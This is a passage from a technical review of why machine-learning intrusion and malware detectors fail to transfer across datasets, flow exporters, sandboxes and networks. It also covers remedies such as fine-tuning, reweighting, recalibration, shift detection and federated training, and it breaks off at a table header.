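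The creators of CIC-IDS2017 labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker and a victim during a scheduled attack. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, warn that this practice can mark ordinary background traffic as malicious. It also labels failed attempts as attacks. Engelen and colleagues found that the attacker sent no data in most of the flows labelled as web password guessing or cross-site scripting.

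### The same packets through another exporter

Pinto and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They reconverted part of the raw packets of UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 into flows with HERA, a tool built on the Argus exporter. They then trained four kinds of tree-based detector on each version. The table gives the random forest's macro-F1 over all classes.

| Dataset | Version | Flows | Attack share | Macro-F1 |
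|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Original | 1,140,045 | 21.6% | 49.4% |
| UNSW-NB15 | HERA | 777,096 | 6.6% | 60.5% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | Original | 1,668,530 | 16.0% | 84.2% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | HERA | 1,381,043 | 14.1% | 98.4% |

The attack share of UNSW-NB15 fell by more than two thirds from the original version to the new one. Flagging every flow as an attack would give a binary F1 of 0.36 on the original and 0.12 on the new version. Most of the change is in the Generic class, which shrank from 180,076 flows to 11,468. Pinto and colleagues attribute the extra flows in the original to Zeek, a second exporter that the dataset's creators had combined with Argus.

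In CIC-IDS2017, the count for password guessing against file-transfer servers fell from 7,938 flows to 4,003, as one would expect if the original exporter had split each connection in two. The count for Slowloris, an attack that holds connections open, rose from 5,796 to 8,729, perhaps because of the shorter time limit.

Pinto and colleagues interpret the higher scores as better generalisation. However, they always trained and tested on the same version, and they both rebuilt and relabelled the flows, so the scores combine the effects of both changes. To measure how much a change of exporter harms detection, they would have to train a detector on one version and test it on the other.

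### One feature with two vocabularies

In at least one well-known case, detectors failed to transfer even though the network was the same. A group at the University of Liverpool trained detectors on the NSL-KDD dataset, tested them on gureKDD, and then swapped the two. F1 was about 99% within a dataset but mostly below 10% across datasets, and never above 36%. Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen (2021) looked for the cause in a follow-up study, *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems*. They trained a random forest of 5,000 trees on each dataset, scored every tree separately on the other dataset, and examined which features mattered most in the best and worst trees.

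This led the researchers to the "service" feature, which names the application protocol. It has 70 possible values in NSL-KDD and 24 in gureKDD. Web traffic is always "http" in gureKDD, but NSL-KDD has four names for it, depending on the port. They renamed the gureKDD services to match NSL-KDD and repeated the tests.

| Trained on → tested on | Algorithm | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
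| NSL-KDD → gureKDD | Random forest | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| NSL-KDD → gureKDD | AdaBoost | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| gureKDD → NSL-KDD | Random forest | 0.04 | 0.91–0.93 |
| gureKDD → NSL-KDD | AdaBoost | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The new service names may not account for the whole improvement. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that attacks made up 2% to 4% of the gureKDD test data before the correction and about 59% afterwards, so the two tests seem to have used different versions of the dataset. A change in the share of attacks affects recall less than F1. The random forest's implied recall on gureKDD rose from at most a third to about 99%. On NSL-KDD, where the attack share appears unchanged, it rose from about 2% to more than 80%. But if gureKDD changed, so did the training data for the NSL-KDD result. Repeating the test on the newer data with the old service names would show how much the new ones contributed.

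GureKDD and NSL-KDD both come from 1998 recordings of a simulated military network, although Al-Riyami and colleagues describe them as coming from different networks. In *Generation of the database gurekddcup* (2016), Perona, Arbelaitz and colleagues explain that they built gureKDD from these recordings. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of the KDD Cup 1999 data, which came from the same recordings. A difference between networks therefore cannot have caused the original failure. The corrected scores also do not show that detectors transfer between networks, because many of the same connections probably appear in both datasets.

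Some detectors still failed on particular attacks after the correction. Al-Riyami and colleagues grouped the attacks into four categories and trained a random forest of 50 trees on NSL-KDD. Its F1 on gureKDD was 0.98 for denial of service, 0.62 for probing and 0.004 for unauthorised remote access.

A similar mismatch could explain why Hossain and colleagues' random forest did worse than chance in both directions. It also relied partly on a "service" feature taken from two separate datasets.

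### What a shared NetFlow feature set fixes

As a remedy, Sarhan and colleagues proposed two common feature sets, with 12 and 43 features, based on NetFlow, a widely used format for flow records. They converted UNSW-NB15, BoT-IoT, ToN-IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to both. According to Pinto and colleagues, within-dataset accuracy was consistently higher with the 43 features than with each dataset's own features.

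If one exporter produces all the datasets, byte counts are defined the same way and protocols have the same names in each. The feature set does not specify where to record traffic, whether to sample packets, how to label flows or what time limit to use. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that dataset creators rarely publish their extraction settings. Datasets released only as flow records cannot be converted properly, because the conversion needs the packets. The survey found that researchers had not yet agreed on a standard feature set.

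The same formula can also measure different things on different networks. One KDD feature counts how many of the last 100 connections went to the same machine. Those 100 connections might span a second on a busy network and an hour on a quiet one.

Detectors have failed to transfer even between datasets with the same features. Layeghy and Portmann's supervised detectors transferred badly between the 43-feature versions of the four datasets that Sarhan and colleagues converted. Cantone and colleagues describe a detector by Popoola and colleagues that was trained on ToN-IoT and tested on three datasets with a common NetFlow feature set. Its F1 was 94.9% on ToN-IoT, 62.8% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 29.2% on BoT-IoT. Conflicting feature definitions can ruin a particular comparison, as they probably did in Liverpool, but they do not explain transfer failures in general.

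### Audits of the CIC datasets

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017. Most of this was rebuilding. The number of benign flows fell by 447,362 once leftovers rejoined their connections, while the class counts imply that only about 9,100 flows moved from an attack class to a new "attempted" category. (The published table also gives 447,362 as the number of attempted flows, apparently by mistake.)

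Rosay and colleagues made a separate correction, LycoS-IDS2017, with their own exporter. To repair broken connections, Engelen and colleagues joined the closing packets to the rest of the flow, whereas the LycoS exporter discards them. The resulting datasets agree closely on some attacks and differ greatly on others.

| Attack | Original flows | Engelen and colleagues | LycoS-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
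| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,973 | 4,003 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 735 |
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 4,866 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 1,360 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 661 |

The web attacks differ mainly because Engelen and colleagues removed the attack label from connections in which the attacker sent no data, while LycoS seems to have kept it. Both choices are defensible, since an empty connection may be part of an attack but gives a detector little to recognise. A detector trained on one version would still score lower on the other, although both describe the same packets. Catillo and colleagues complain that the growing number of corrected versions makes it hard to keep experiments up to date.

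Some doubts about the labels are hard to resolve. Rosay and colleagues found flows from the attacker's own address that looked like port scans but were labelled "benign". One of the dataset's creators told them to trust the labels over the official description wherever the two conflicted, and the labelling software is not public.

The errors were easy to overlook because they barely affected overall scores. Engelen and colleagues' random forest had an accuracy of 0.99 before and after the correction, but its F1 score rose from 0.60 to 0.99 for botnet traffic and from 0.77 to 0.95 for web password guessing.

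Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) audited the labels of both CIC datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. Cantone and colleagues give the resulting error rates as 6.67% for CIC-IDS2017 and 7.53% for CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and report that errors affect more than 75% of the flows for some attacks.

If all of these errors confuse attacks with benign traffic, a perfect detector's output would differ from 6.67% of the labels in CIC-IDS2017. The F1 score of Cantone and colleagues' random forest implies that its output matched about 99.9% of them. In that case, the model must have learned nearly all the labelling mistakes along with the attacks. Repeating those mistakes on another dataset would count as errors unless that dataset's labels contained the same mistakes. The real effect may be smaller, because labels that confuse two types of attack would not affect a binary detector in this way.

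### Correction did not improve transfer

Correcting measurement and labelling errors did not improve transfer between the two CIC networks in Cantone and colleagues' tests. The average MCC after transfer was about 0.36 between the original datasets and 0.19 between the corrected LycoS versions, which suggests that these errors were not the main reason detectors fail between the two networks. Within a single network, however, Campos's detectors did much better on held-out campaigns in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 than in the original.

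This is good evidence that miscalculated features and split connections were not the main obstacle to transfer between these two networks, but it does not prove that they were harmless. Similar versions of CICFlowMeter produced both original datasets, so the datasets probably shared many of its errors. If an attack tool left the same recognisable traces in 2017 and 2018, a detector could have used them in both datasets, and the correction would have removed that advantage.

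The LycoS versions also differ from the originals because Cantone and colleagues left out the two days of infiltration attacks in 2018 and kept only 10 million of about 47 million benign flows. They labelled the 2018 flows from the official attack schedule, which they call the best available method, though they acknowledge that precise labelling is still difficult. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how much label errors affect transfer.

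### Malware detectors outside the sandbox

Detectors that monitor individual computers have a similar problem. Many classify a program by its trace, a list of the program's actions, such as opening files and starting processes. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious programs safely, but a detector in use has to work on endpoints, the computers that people use.

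Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the difference with three published types of detector in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. Their sandbox traces came from two commercial services and covered about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs. Their endpoint data, recorded by a security company on Windows computers in more than 100 countries in 2018, contained about a million traces of 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The researchers trained the detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The table gives the approximate recall of the best type of detector at a false positive rate of 1%.

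| Training traces | Test traces | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Same sandbox | 95% |
| Sandbox | Endpoints | 17% |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49% |

Detectors trained on data from one of the two sandboxes also performed worse on data from the other. When the researchers chose a detector's settings with data from its training sandbox, recall fell from 95% to 61% in one direction and from 93% to 18% in the other. The two test sets contained partly different programs, so the difference between sandboxes may not account for the whole drop.

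Program traces from a sandbox contain artifacts of that sandbox. A file name connected with Spotify appeared in the traces of 3% of the training programs in one sandbox, all of them malicious, probably because of the software installed there. On endpoints, it appeared for 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Some malware also stops early when it detects a sandbox, so very short traces indicate malware in sandboxes but not on endpoints.

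Kaya and colleagues went further than most network studies by separating the drop caused by a different mix of malware from the drop caused by a different source of traces. Security products pass a program to a behavioural detector only if quicker checks, such as signatures, have failed to classify it, so the endpoint data contain harder cases. When the researchers resampled the malware in the sandbox test to match the mix of families on endpoints, recall fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although the traces still came from the sandbox. On real endpoint traces, recall was 16.7%.

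Of the 76.5-point drop, 30 points therefore came from the mix of malware. The other 46.5 came from the change of environment and anything else the resampling did not match, such as the benign programs. Almost 8% of the benign programs in the endpoint test were updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software, which look suspicious because they alter sensitive parts of the system. The endpoint test had only about 400 malicious programs, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points on the 17% recall and 5 points on the 49%. The researchers used test data to choose each detector's settings, so all the scores are somewhat optimistic.

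*Whetstones* (2026), a later study of host detectors, reports that thresholds set on a physical machine gave a false positive rate of 92% on virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Setting the thresholds separately for each machine reduced this to 12%. Most of the false alarms therefore came from differences in what counts as unusual on each machine, which an operator can measure without any examples of malware.

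### How much of the drop belongs to the network?

The share of the performance drop caused by the change of network varies from case to case, and published tests seldom allow anyone to calculate it. For NSL-KDD and gureKDD it is zero, because both came from the same simulated network. In Cantone and colleagues' tests on the two CIC networks, average MCC fell by about 0.67 after transfer. The training and test data in each test came from the same exporter, so the exporter probably explains little of this drop. The networks, the attack settings, the labels and leakage in the within-dataset tests account for the rest in unknown proportions, so 0.67 is best read as a rough upper limit on the network's contribution in that experiment.

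To isolate the effect of the network, researchers would need two networks, A and B, and two exporters, X and Y. They would train a detector on flows from network A and exporter X, then run the same attack commands again on both networks with the same settings. They would label the flows from the attack program's log of the connections it opened, which avoids the errors of labelling by time. They would export the packets from each network with both X and Y, giving four tests, one for each combination of network and exporter.

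| Test data | What has changed since training |
|---|---|
| Network A, exporter X | A new run of the attack |
| Network A, exporter Y | A new run and the exporter |
| Network B, exporter X | A new run and the network |
| Network B, exporter Y | A new run, the exporter and the network |

Suppose recall in the four tests is 95%, 85%, 80% and 40%. Changing only the exporter lowers recall by 10 points and changing only the network lowers it by 15, but changing both lowers it by 55. The other 30 points are lost only when both change, so attributing them to the network would be wrong. Researchers would have to make the same comparison for the false positive rate, using each network's own benign traffic, and repeat it on several pairs of networks. Verkerken and colleagues' ConCap tool can already run identical attack commands in different places, so the harder part is probably obtaining raw packets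 of benign traffic from enough real networks.

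## Training on the network to be protected

If detectors fail because the network changes, the obvious remedy is to train each one on traffic from the network it will protect. The source and target are then the same, so a within-dataset test estimates the error the operator cares about, provided the test doesn't split an attack campaign between training and test data and the traffic doesn't change later. But few organisations have many labelled attacks of their own, so researchers have looked for ways to manage with less local data.

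### Fine-tuning

Full local training starts with an untrained detector and needs labelled flows of every kind the detector should recognise. Fine-tuning starts with a detector trained elsewhere and continues its training on a small labelled sample from the target network. For a neural network, this means adjusting its parameters slightly over a few more rounds of training. If the detector has already learned what attacks have in common, a small sample may be enough to adapt it to the target network.

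Training a detector on data from the new network can make it forget its earlier training. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, trained a neural network on part of CIC-IDS2017 and then fine-tuned it on data with new attacks. After fine-tuning, its recall was 98.3% on the new attacks but only 10.4% on the old ones. Keeping the first layer of the network fixed raised recall on the old attacks to 24.4%. The researchers' own method, which also penalises changes in how the network represents flows and averages the new parameters with the old, reached 75.4% on the old attacks and 98.8% on the new ones.

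All of these methods used only the new data. Mixing the source flows into the local sample should reduce forgetting, but privacy rules or storage limits may prevent an operator from keeping those flows.

### Reweighting the source data

Reweighting requires no labels from the target. The detector trains on labelled source flows, but each flow counts in proportion to

*w*(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*) / *p*_source(*x*)

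which is how much more common flows with features *x* are on the target. Let *l*(*x*) be a detector's error rate on such flows. Its overall error on the target is Σ *p*_target(*x*) *l*(*x*), which equals Σ *p*_source(*x*) *w*(*x*) *l*(*x*), a weighted average over source flows. This works if *l*(*x*) is the same on both networks, as it is under covariate shift, and if every kind of flow on the target also occurs on the source.

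Suppose flows come in only two sorts, short and long, and training has to choose between detectors A and B.

| | Short flows | Long flows |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the source | 90% | 10% |
| Share on the target | 40% | 60% |
| Weight *w* | 0.44 | 6 |
| Error rate of A | 2% | 30% |
| Error rate of B | 10% | 5% |

On the source, A has an error of 4.8% and B has 9.5%, so ordinary training would choose A. With the weights, A's error becomes 0.9 × 0.44 × 2% + 0.1 × 6 × 30% = 18.8%, and B's becomes 7%. These are their true error rates on the target, so reweighted training chooses B. A more flexible detector that matched A on short flows and B on long ones would be the best choice on both networks, so reweighting helps mainly when a detector has to give up accuracy on one kind of flow to gain it on another.

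Now suppose there is also concept shift, and half of the long flows have the opposite label on the target because its file transfer policy is different. If B is equally accurate on both halves under the source's labels, it mislabels 50% of long flows on the target, and its overall error there is 34%. The weighted estimate is still 7% because it uses the source's labels.

If the source has no long flows, their weight is undefined. Short flows get a weight of 0.4, and B's weighted error is 4%. That figure leaves out the long flows, which make up 60% of the target's traffic, so the true error could be anything from 4% to 64%.

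In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to tell source flows from target flows, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a flow a probability *c* of coming from the target, the weight is *c*/(1 − *c*). Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. A common rule estimates this size by dividing the number of flows by the average squared weight, which is 3.8 in this example, so 10,000 source flows would count as about 2,650.

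### General and tailored detectors on four datasets

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, in *Towards a General Model for Intrusion Detection*, compared general and local detectors on four datasets with the same 77 features. These were the two CIC datasets, AndMal17 (traffic from Android malware) and SDN20 (traffic from a software-defined network). They trained a general detector on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, then retrained it with 20,000 labelled flows from the fourth. They also trained a fully local detector on half of the fourth dataset, between 50,000 and 250,000 flows. The table gives the MCC of the best of three algorithms.

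| Target dataset | General | General plus 20,000 local flows | Fully local |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndMal17 | 0.023 | 0.251 | 0.647 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.626 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.260 | 0.853 | 0.928 |
| SDN20 | 0.180 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| **Average** | **0.272** | **0.774** | **0.893** |

Zoppi and colleagues conclude that tailoring a general detector can give good results with less data than training a local one. The tailored detector improves greatly on the general one, but the experiment doesn't compare it with a detector trained only on the same 20,000 local flows. If that detector also scored 0.999 on SDN20, the other three datasets would have contributed nothing.

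Leakage may also have raised the local scores, if the researchers split each dataset at random. Even so, the fully local detector missed 51.7% of the attacks in AndMal17.

A second design, which scored much better, passes each flow through 16 algorithms and trains a detector on their outputs. The detector had an average MCC of 0.794 without retraining on the target network, but Zoppi and colleagues explain that the 16 algorithms themselves train on some of the target's data. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, more than 90% of the detector's feature importance came from one of these algorithms, a nearest-neighbour classifier that learns from labels, so the detector still relied largely on training data from the target.

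### The cost of local labels

*Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of methods for learning from very small samples, covers studies with between one and 20 labelled examples per attack class. If a class has only five examples, one wrong label corrupts 20% of the detector's training data for that attack. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (2026) warns that each mislabelled flow can severely distort what the detector learns about a new class, whereas a large sample would dilute the error.

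Finding the attacks takes more work. If a share *p* of flows are attacks, an analyst must inspect about 1/*p* random flows to find one. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues simulated this search in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) and found that concentrating on flows that had raised alarms reduced the number of inspections by a factor of five to eight. If 0.1% of flows are attacks, collecting 2,000 attack flows would take about two million random inspections, or 250,000 to 400,000 with the help of alarms. But alarms lead analysts to attacks that the current detector already flags, so the new training data would contain few of the attacks it misses.

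*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that labelling 0.01% of a stream of a million samples per day, or 100 samples, would take analysts eight hours, about five minutes per sample. Analysts could work faster by labelling a whole campaign at once, but thousands of flows from one campaign add little information.

A small organisation may have no recorded attacks. It can use attacks recorded on other networks, but the detector may then learn to tell the networks apart instead of telling attacks from normal traffic. Launching attacks on its own network avoids this problem, but only provides examples of attacks the organisation has thought of.

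An anomaly detector needs no attack examples, but its training traffic has to be clean. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 1% of the training flows exceed it, but 2% of the training flows come from an already infected computer. Even if the detector gives these flows the highest scores, the threshold falls in the middle of them, so the detector will miss half of the infected computer's traffic while the operator sees reassuringly few alarms.

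Regular retraining gives attackers more chances to interfere. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe an attacker who controls some of the sensors in an industrial plant and changes their readings slowly enough to avoid an alarm. The system records the altered readings as normal, and the detector learns to accept them the next time it is trained.

### The network changes after training

Training a detector on the network it will protect removes the difference between source and target networks, but the detector still learns from past traffic and has to classify future traffic. Michel and colleagues measured the effect of this time gap on UGR16, a dataset from the summer of 2016 that adds attacks to background traffic from a real provider. They divided each week into two periods. With ordinary flow features, a detector trained and tested on different flows from the same period had an average MCC of 0.93.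 When they trained on one period and tested on the next, MCC fell as low as 0.046.

Leakage probably inflates the 0.93, but 0.046 is close to guessing, and the detector had trained on the same network only days before.

Training on more days of data from the same network did not always help. Detectors using features that describe groups of communicating machines had an average MCC 0.22 lower when trained on the first five days than when trained on the first two. Michel and colleagues then selected features whose distributions changed little over time. In one period, a detector with the selected features had an MCC of 0.32, compared with 0.03 for one with the ordinary features. They acknowledge that a feature's relation to the label can change even if its distribution stays the same.

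### How much of the failure comes from new attacks?

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (June 2026) re-examines two CIC datasets and helps to separate gradual change from the arrival of new attacks. It compares three ways of splitting 876,000 flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each with 60% for training. The table gives the results for a random forest that sorts flows into 15 classes. Two other algorithms gave similar results.

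| Training data | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Random 60% | 0.807 | 0.907 |
| Earliest 60% of each class | 0.787 | 0.891 |
| Earliest 60% of the whole dataset | 0.021 | 0.026 |

With the second split, the detector still trains on every attack class, and its score hardly falls. With the third, seven attack classes appear only in the test data, and its recall on each is zero. The paper therefore attributes the collapse to unseen attacks, not to gradual drift.

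Part of this result was inevitable, because a classifier cannot assign a class that was missing from its training data. The forest could still have raised an alarm by labelling a new attack as one it had been trained on, but the published scores imply that it labelled at least three quarters of the attack flows benign.

The evidence that gradual drift is harmless is weaker. The recording covers ten days, and most attacks ran on only one or two of them, so the earliest 60% and latest 40% of an attack class often come from the same campaign. The small drop from 0.807 to 0.787 shows that attacks change little while they are running, but it doesn't measure how much the same attack would change over six months.

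The paper also tests recalibration, a lightweight form of local adaptation that leaves the detector unchanged and uses labelled local flows to adjust how its scores are converted to probabilities. A random forest trained on benign and DDoS flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was tested on two days of CIC-DDoS2019, which consists mostly of DDoS attacks. The earliest flows of each day were used for recalibration. Calibration error is the average gap between the detector's confidence and how often it is right.

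| Labelled share of the target | Day 1 MCC | Day 1 calibration error | Day 2 MCC | Day 2 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.043 | 0.93 | −0.078 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 0.41 | 0.712 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.249 | 0.11 | 0.693 | 0.02 |

On the second day, the detector already ranked most attacks above benign flows, and only its threshold was wrong. On the first day, its ranking was poor, which recalibration could not fix. Calibration error fell on both days, so an operator who monitored only that error would have thought both detectors had recovered. Even the better detector flagged at least 18% of benign flows after recalibration. Recalibrating on 1% of the target data required between 12,000 and 21,000 labelled flows.

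Reweighting would probably not have helped much either. For the feature that differed most between the datasets, the paper gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.79, so at least 79% of flows in one dataset fall in a range that holds at most 21% of flows in the other. The benign share also fell, from about 38% to 3%, but prior shift of that size could produce a statistic of at most 0.35. Most of the difference must therefore come from changes in what the attacks or the benign flows look like.

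### A method that detects a shift and adapts to it

Because labels are expensive, some researchers try to update detectors without them. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, propose a method with the following steps:

1. **Learn a representation.** A neural network trains on labelled flows until benign flows have similar internal representations and attacks have different ones.
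2. **Label new flows.** The method measures how similar each flow is to the average benign representation. It fits one bell curve to the scores of benign training flows and another to those of attacks. A new flow gets the label of whichever curve makes its score more likely. This is a pseudo-label, since no person has checked it.
3. **Detect a shift.** The method converts the scores into probabilities of being benign and compares their histograms for old and new flows. It then mixes the old and new flows at random many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.
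4. **Explain the shift.** It looks for a small set of old and new flows that together reproduce the new histogram.
5. **Adapt.** A copy of the network trains on those flows. A penalty discourages it from changing which flows it treats as similar, to limit forgetting.

The "explanation" is a list of representative flows. An analyst would still have to work out why the traffic changed.

Mousavipour and colleagues tested the method on ten years of traffic from Kyoto University. They trained it on data from 2007, adapted it to data from 2011 and tested it on data from 2011 to 2014. They also trained it on CIC-IDS2017 and adapted it to CIC-DDoS2019. Their F1 scores were up to 11.72% higher than those of OWAD, an earlier method for adapting to shifts, and up to 7.42% higher than those of SSF, which stores selected past flows.

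The CIC test is weak evidence that this would work on a real network. CIC-DDoS2019 had so few benign flows that the researchers generated more by interpolating between existing ones, and 98% of the benign flows in the final dataset were synthetic. They seem to have done this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so some test flows may be blends of training flows. They also gave the detector IP addresses and timestamps, which are well-known shortcuts in these datasets.

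A more basic limitation of pseudo-labels is that they pass the old detector's mistakes on to the adapted one. If a new attack resembles benign traffic, the old detector labels it benign, and the adapted one learns to do the same with more confidence. The same happens when a policy changes, because the old detector keeps applying the old policy. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a study by Kan and colleagues in which a malware detector got worse as it retrained on its own unchecked labels.

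The shift detector can also raise false alarms about changes in the traffic itself. Mixing old and new flows at random ignores bursts, so a nightly backup that appears in only one sample could look like a shift.

### Harmless and damaging change

A change in traffic does not necessarily make detection worse. In the two-bin example, if short flows rise from 90% to 99% of the source network's traffic, Detector A's error falls from 4.8% to 2.3% because it is good at short flows. A test for any change in the traffic would still report a shift, and the operator might replace a detector that had just improved. Conversely, a change of policy can raise the error rate while the traffic stays exactly the same, so no shift detector would report a change.

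Fernández-Barrios and colleagues measured how well shift detectors identify changes that make updating a model worthwhile. At 250 moments when a shift detector signalled an update, they compared the old model with a newly trained one over the next five blocks of traffic. The size of the measured shift had almost no correlation with the benefit of updating (between −0.01 and 0.05), so it was of no use for deciding when to update. The old model's recent balanced accuracy had a correlation of about −0.7 with that benefit, meaning that updating helped most when the old model had been doing badly. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an accurate model has less room for improvement.

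Updating a model unnecessarily can reduce accuracy. When nothing had changed, replacing a model trained on 2,000 flows per class with one trained on 512 lowered balanced accuracy by 1.7 points on CIC-IDS2017, 0.65 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.24 on ToN-IoT. The losses almost disappeared when the new model was also trained on 2,000 flows per class. Keeping the old model unless the new one did better on 32 labelled flows reduced the loss on CIC-IDS2017 to 0.03 points. That check used equal numbers of attack and benign flows, but if only 1% of flows are attacks, a random sample of 32 will usually contain none.

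In 13 tests that kept traffic in its recorded order, updating the model after every alarm never did worse than keeping the old one. A model trained on Wednesday's traffic from CIC-IDS2017 had a balanced accuracy of 52% on Friday's traffic, and updates raised it to 87%. Friday's traffic contained new kinds of attack, and the updates used labelled examples of them. Frequent retraining is therefore a good policy if labels arrive quickly, but most operators will not have labels for a new attack within hours.

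An operator can estimate a detector's false positive rate without labels when attacks are rare. Suppose the detector flags 3% of all flows and the operator is confident that at most 0.1% are attacks. The false positive rate must then be between 2.9% and 3.0%, whatever the recall. Using only local traffic, the operator can raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable.

An operator can't judge recall from the alarm count, because missed attacks raise no alarms. Under the same assumptions, the detector could be catching every attack or none. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector that was trained on data from 2017 and recalibrated for 2019. Its false positive rate stayed under control, but it no longer detected anomalies reliably, and the paper recommends retraining. To find out whether recall has fallen, the operator needs known attacks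 to test against, and may have to launch them on the network.

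## Training on many networks at once

A detector trained only on local traffic has no examples of attacks that haven't yet happened on that network. Other organisations may have recorded them, so researchers have also tried training one detector on traffic from several networks. A rule that depends on a quirk of one network should then fail on the others, which pushes training towards rules that work on all of them.

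### Pooling the data

The simplest method is to merge labelled flows from *K* networks and choose the detector *h* with the lowest average error:

(1/*K*) × Σ *eₖ*(*h*)

Here *eₖ*(*h*) is the detector's error rate on network *k*. This average gives every network the same weight, whereas merging all the recordings gives more weight to networks with more flows. Bertoli, Pereira Junior and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing intrusion detection for heterogeneous networks*, used the 43-feature versions of UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ToN-IoT and BoT-IoT, which together hold 76 million flows. Half of the flows come from BoT-IoT and only 3% from UNSW-NB15, so a detector trained on all of them could do badly on UNSW-NB15 with little increase in its overall error rate.

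Pooling can also create a new shortcut. Suppose a detector can identify only which of the four datasets a flow comes from. It could flag everything from BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT, where most flows are attacks, and nothing from the other two. With a million flows from each dataset, its accuracy would be 87%, although it could not distinguish attacks from benign flows on any single network. Sampling the same share of attacks from every network removes this shortcut.

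### Sharing parameters instead of traffic

Companies are reluctant to pool their traffic because it reveals what their users do and which machines matter most. Federated training lets each site keep its data. Bertoli and colleagues describe one round as follows:

1. A central server sends every site the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on local flows.
3. Each site returns the model's new parameters to the server.
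4. The server combines them into a new shared model, and the cycle starts again.

The standard way to combine them, called federated averaging, is a weighted mean. If site *k* has *nₖ* of the *n* flows and returns parameters *wₖ*, the new model is

*w* = Σ (*nₖ*/*n*) *wₖ*

Averaging parameters from separately trained detectors can give a worse detector than training on pooled data. Suppose a detector has one parameter, the number of unanswered connections per minute above which it flags a machine. At site A, benign machines leave up to 10 connections unanswered and attackers at least 40. At site B, the figures are 30 and 300. Any threshold between 30 and 40 works at both sites, and pooled training would find one. If each site trained alone, site A might choose 25 and site B 165. With equal amounts of data at each site, the average is 95, which misses some attackers at A.

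More rounds can fix this. If each site changes the threshold only when it causes errors there, B keeps 95 while A goes back to 25, and the next average is 60. The two averages after that are 42.5 and 33.75, and 33.75 works at both sites.

If benign machines at B left up to 150 connections unanswered, no threshold would work at both sites, so neither federated nor pooled training could find one. Then λ, the smallest combined error any one detector can have across the two sites, would be above zero. The detector would need another feature, such as the number of computers behind an address, to treat the two sites differently.

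### One detector for two networks

In *A Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Scheme based on Federated Learning*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) compared pooled and federated training on UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT. They removed addresses and ports and used equal numbers of attack and benign flows from each dataset, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They trained a small feed-forward network and an LSTM in three ways. The table gives accuracy in percent.

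| Model | Training data | Tested on UNSW-NB15 | Tested on BoT-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | The other dataset only | 51.3 | 86.2 |
| Feed-forward | Both, pooled | 99.4 | 93.8 |
| Feed-forward | Both, federated | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| LSTM | The other dataset only | 52.3 | 88.5 |
| LSTM | Both, pooled | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| LSTM | Both, federated | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The average F1 score was 95.7% with pooled data and about 91% with federated training. Most of this gap comes from UNSW-NB15, where the federated feed-forward network misclassified 9% of flows and the pooled one fewer than 1%.

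For this pair of networks, the pooled result is evidence against the strong reading of the uniqueness argument, which holds that no shared detector can work. The pooled feed-forward network's two error rates add up to about 7%, so λ is probably at most 0.07 on these balanced samples. But λ can be small even if attacks look different on the two networks, because a flexible model can learn to recognise each network and apply a separate rule to each. Such a model is effectively two local detectors, and neither rule will necessarily work on a third network.

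The experiment also has no detector trained only on the network it was tested on. Adding UNSW-NB15 flows to the training data raised the score on UNSW-NB15 from 51% to 99%, but training on those flows alone, without BoT-IoT, might have achieved the same result.

The pooled feed-forward network caught only 44% of the reconnaissance attacks in BoT-IoT, although it had trained on others of the same kind, while it caught at least 95% of the flooding attacks. A local detector, trained on BoT-IoT alone, would have been especially useful here. If it caught most of the reconnaissance attacks, that would suggest that data from the other networks conflicted with BoT-IoT's. If it missed them too, they were more likely too rare or too similar to benign traffic.

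### Four networks, and what the scores measure

In *Federated Deep Learning for Collaborative Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks* (2021), Popoola, Gui and colleagues used the same four datasets as Bertoli and colleagues. They first trained a separate neural network on each dataset and tested it on all four. The table gives the results, in percent, for the network trained on ToN-IoT.

| Tested on | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
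|---|---|---|---|---|
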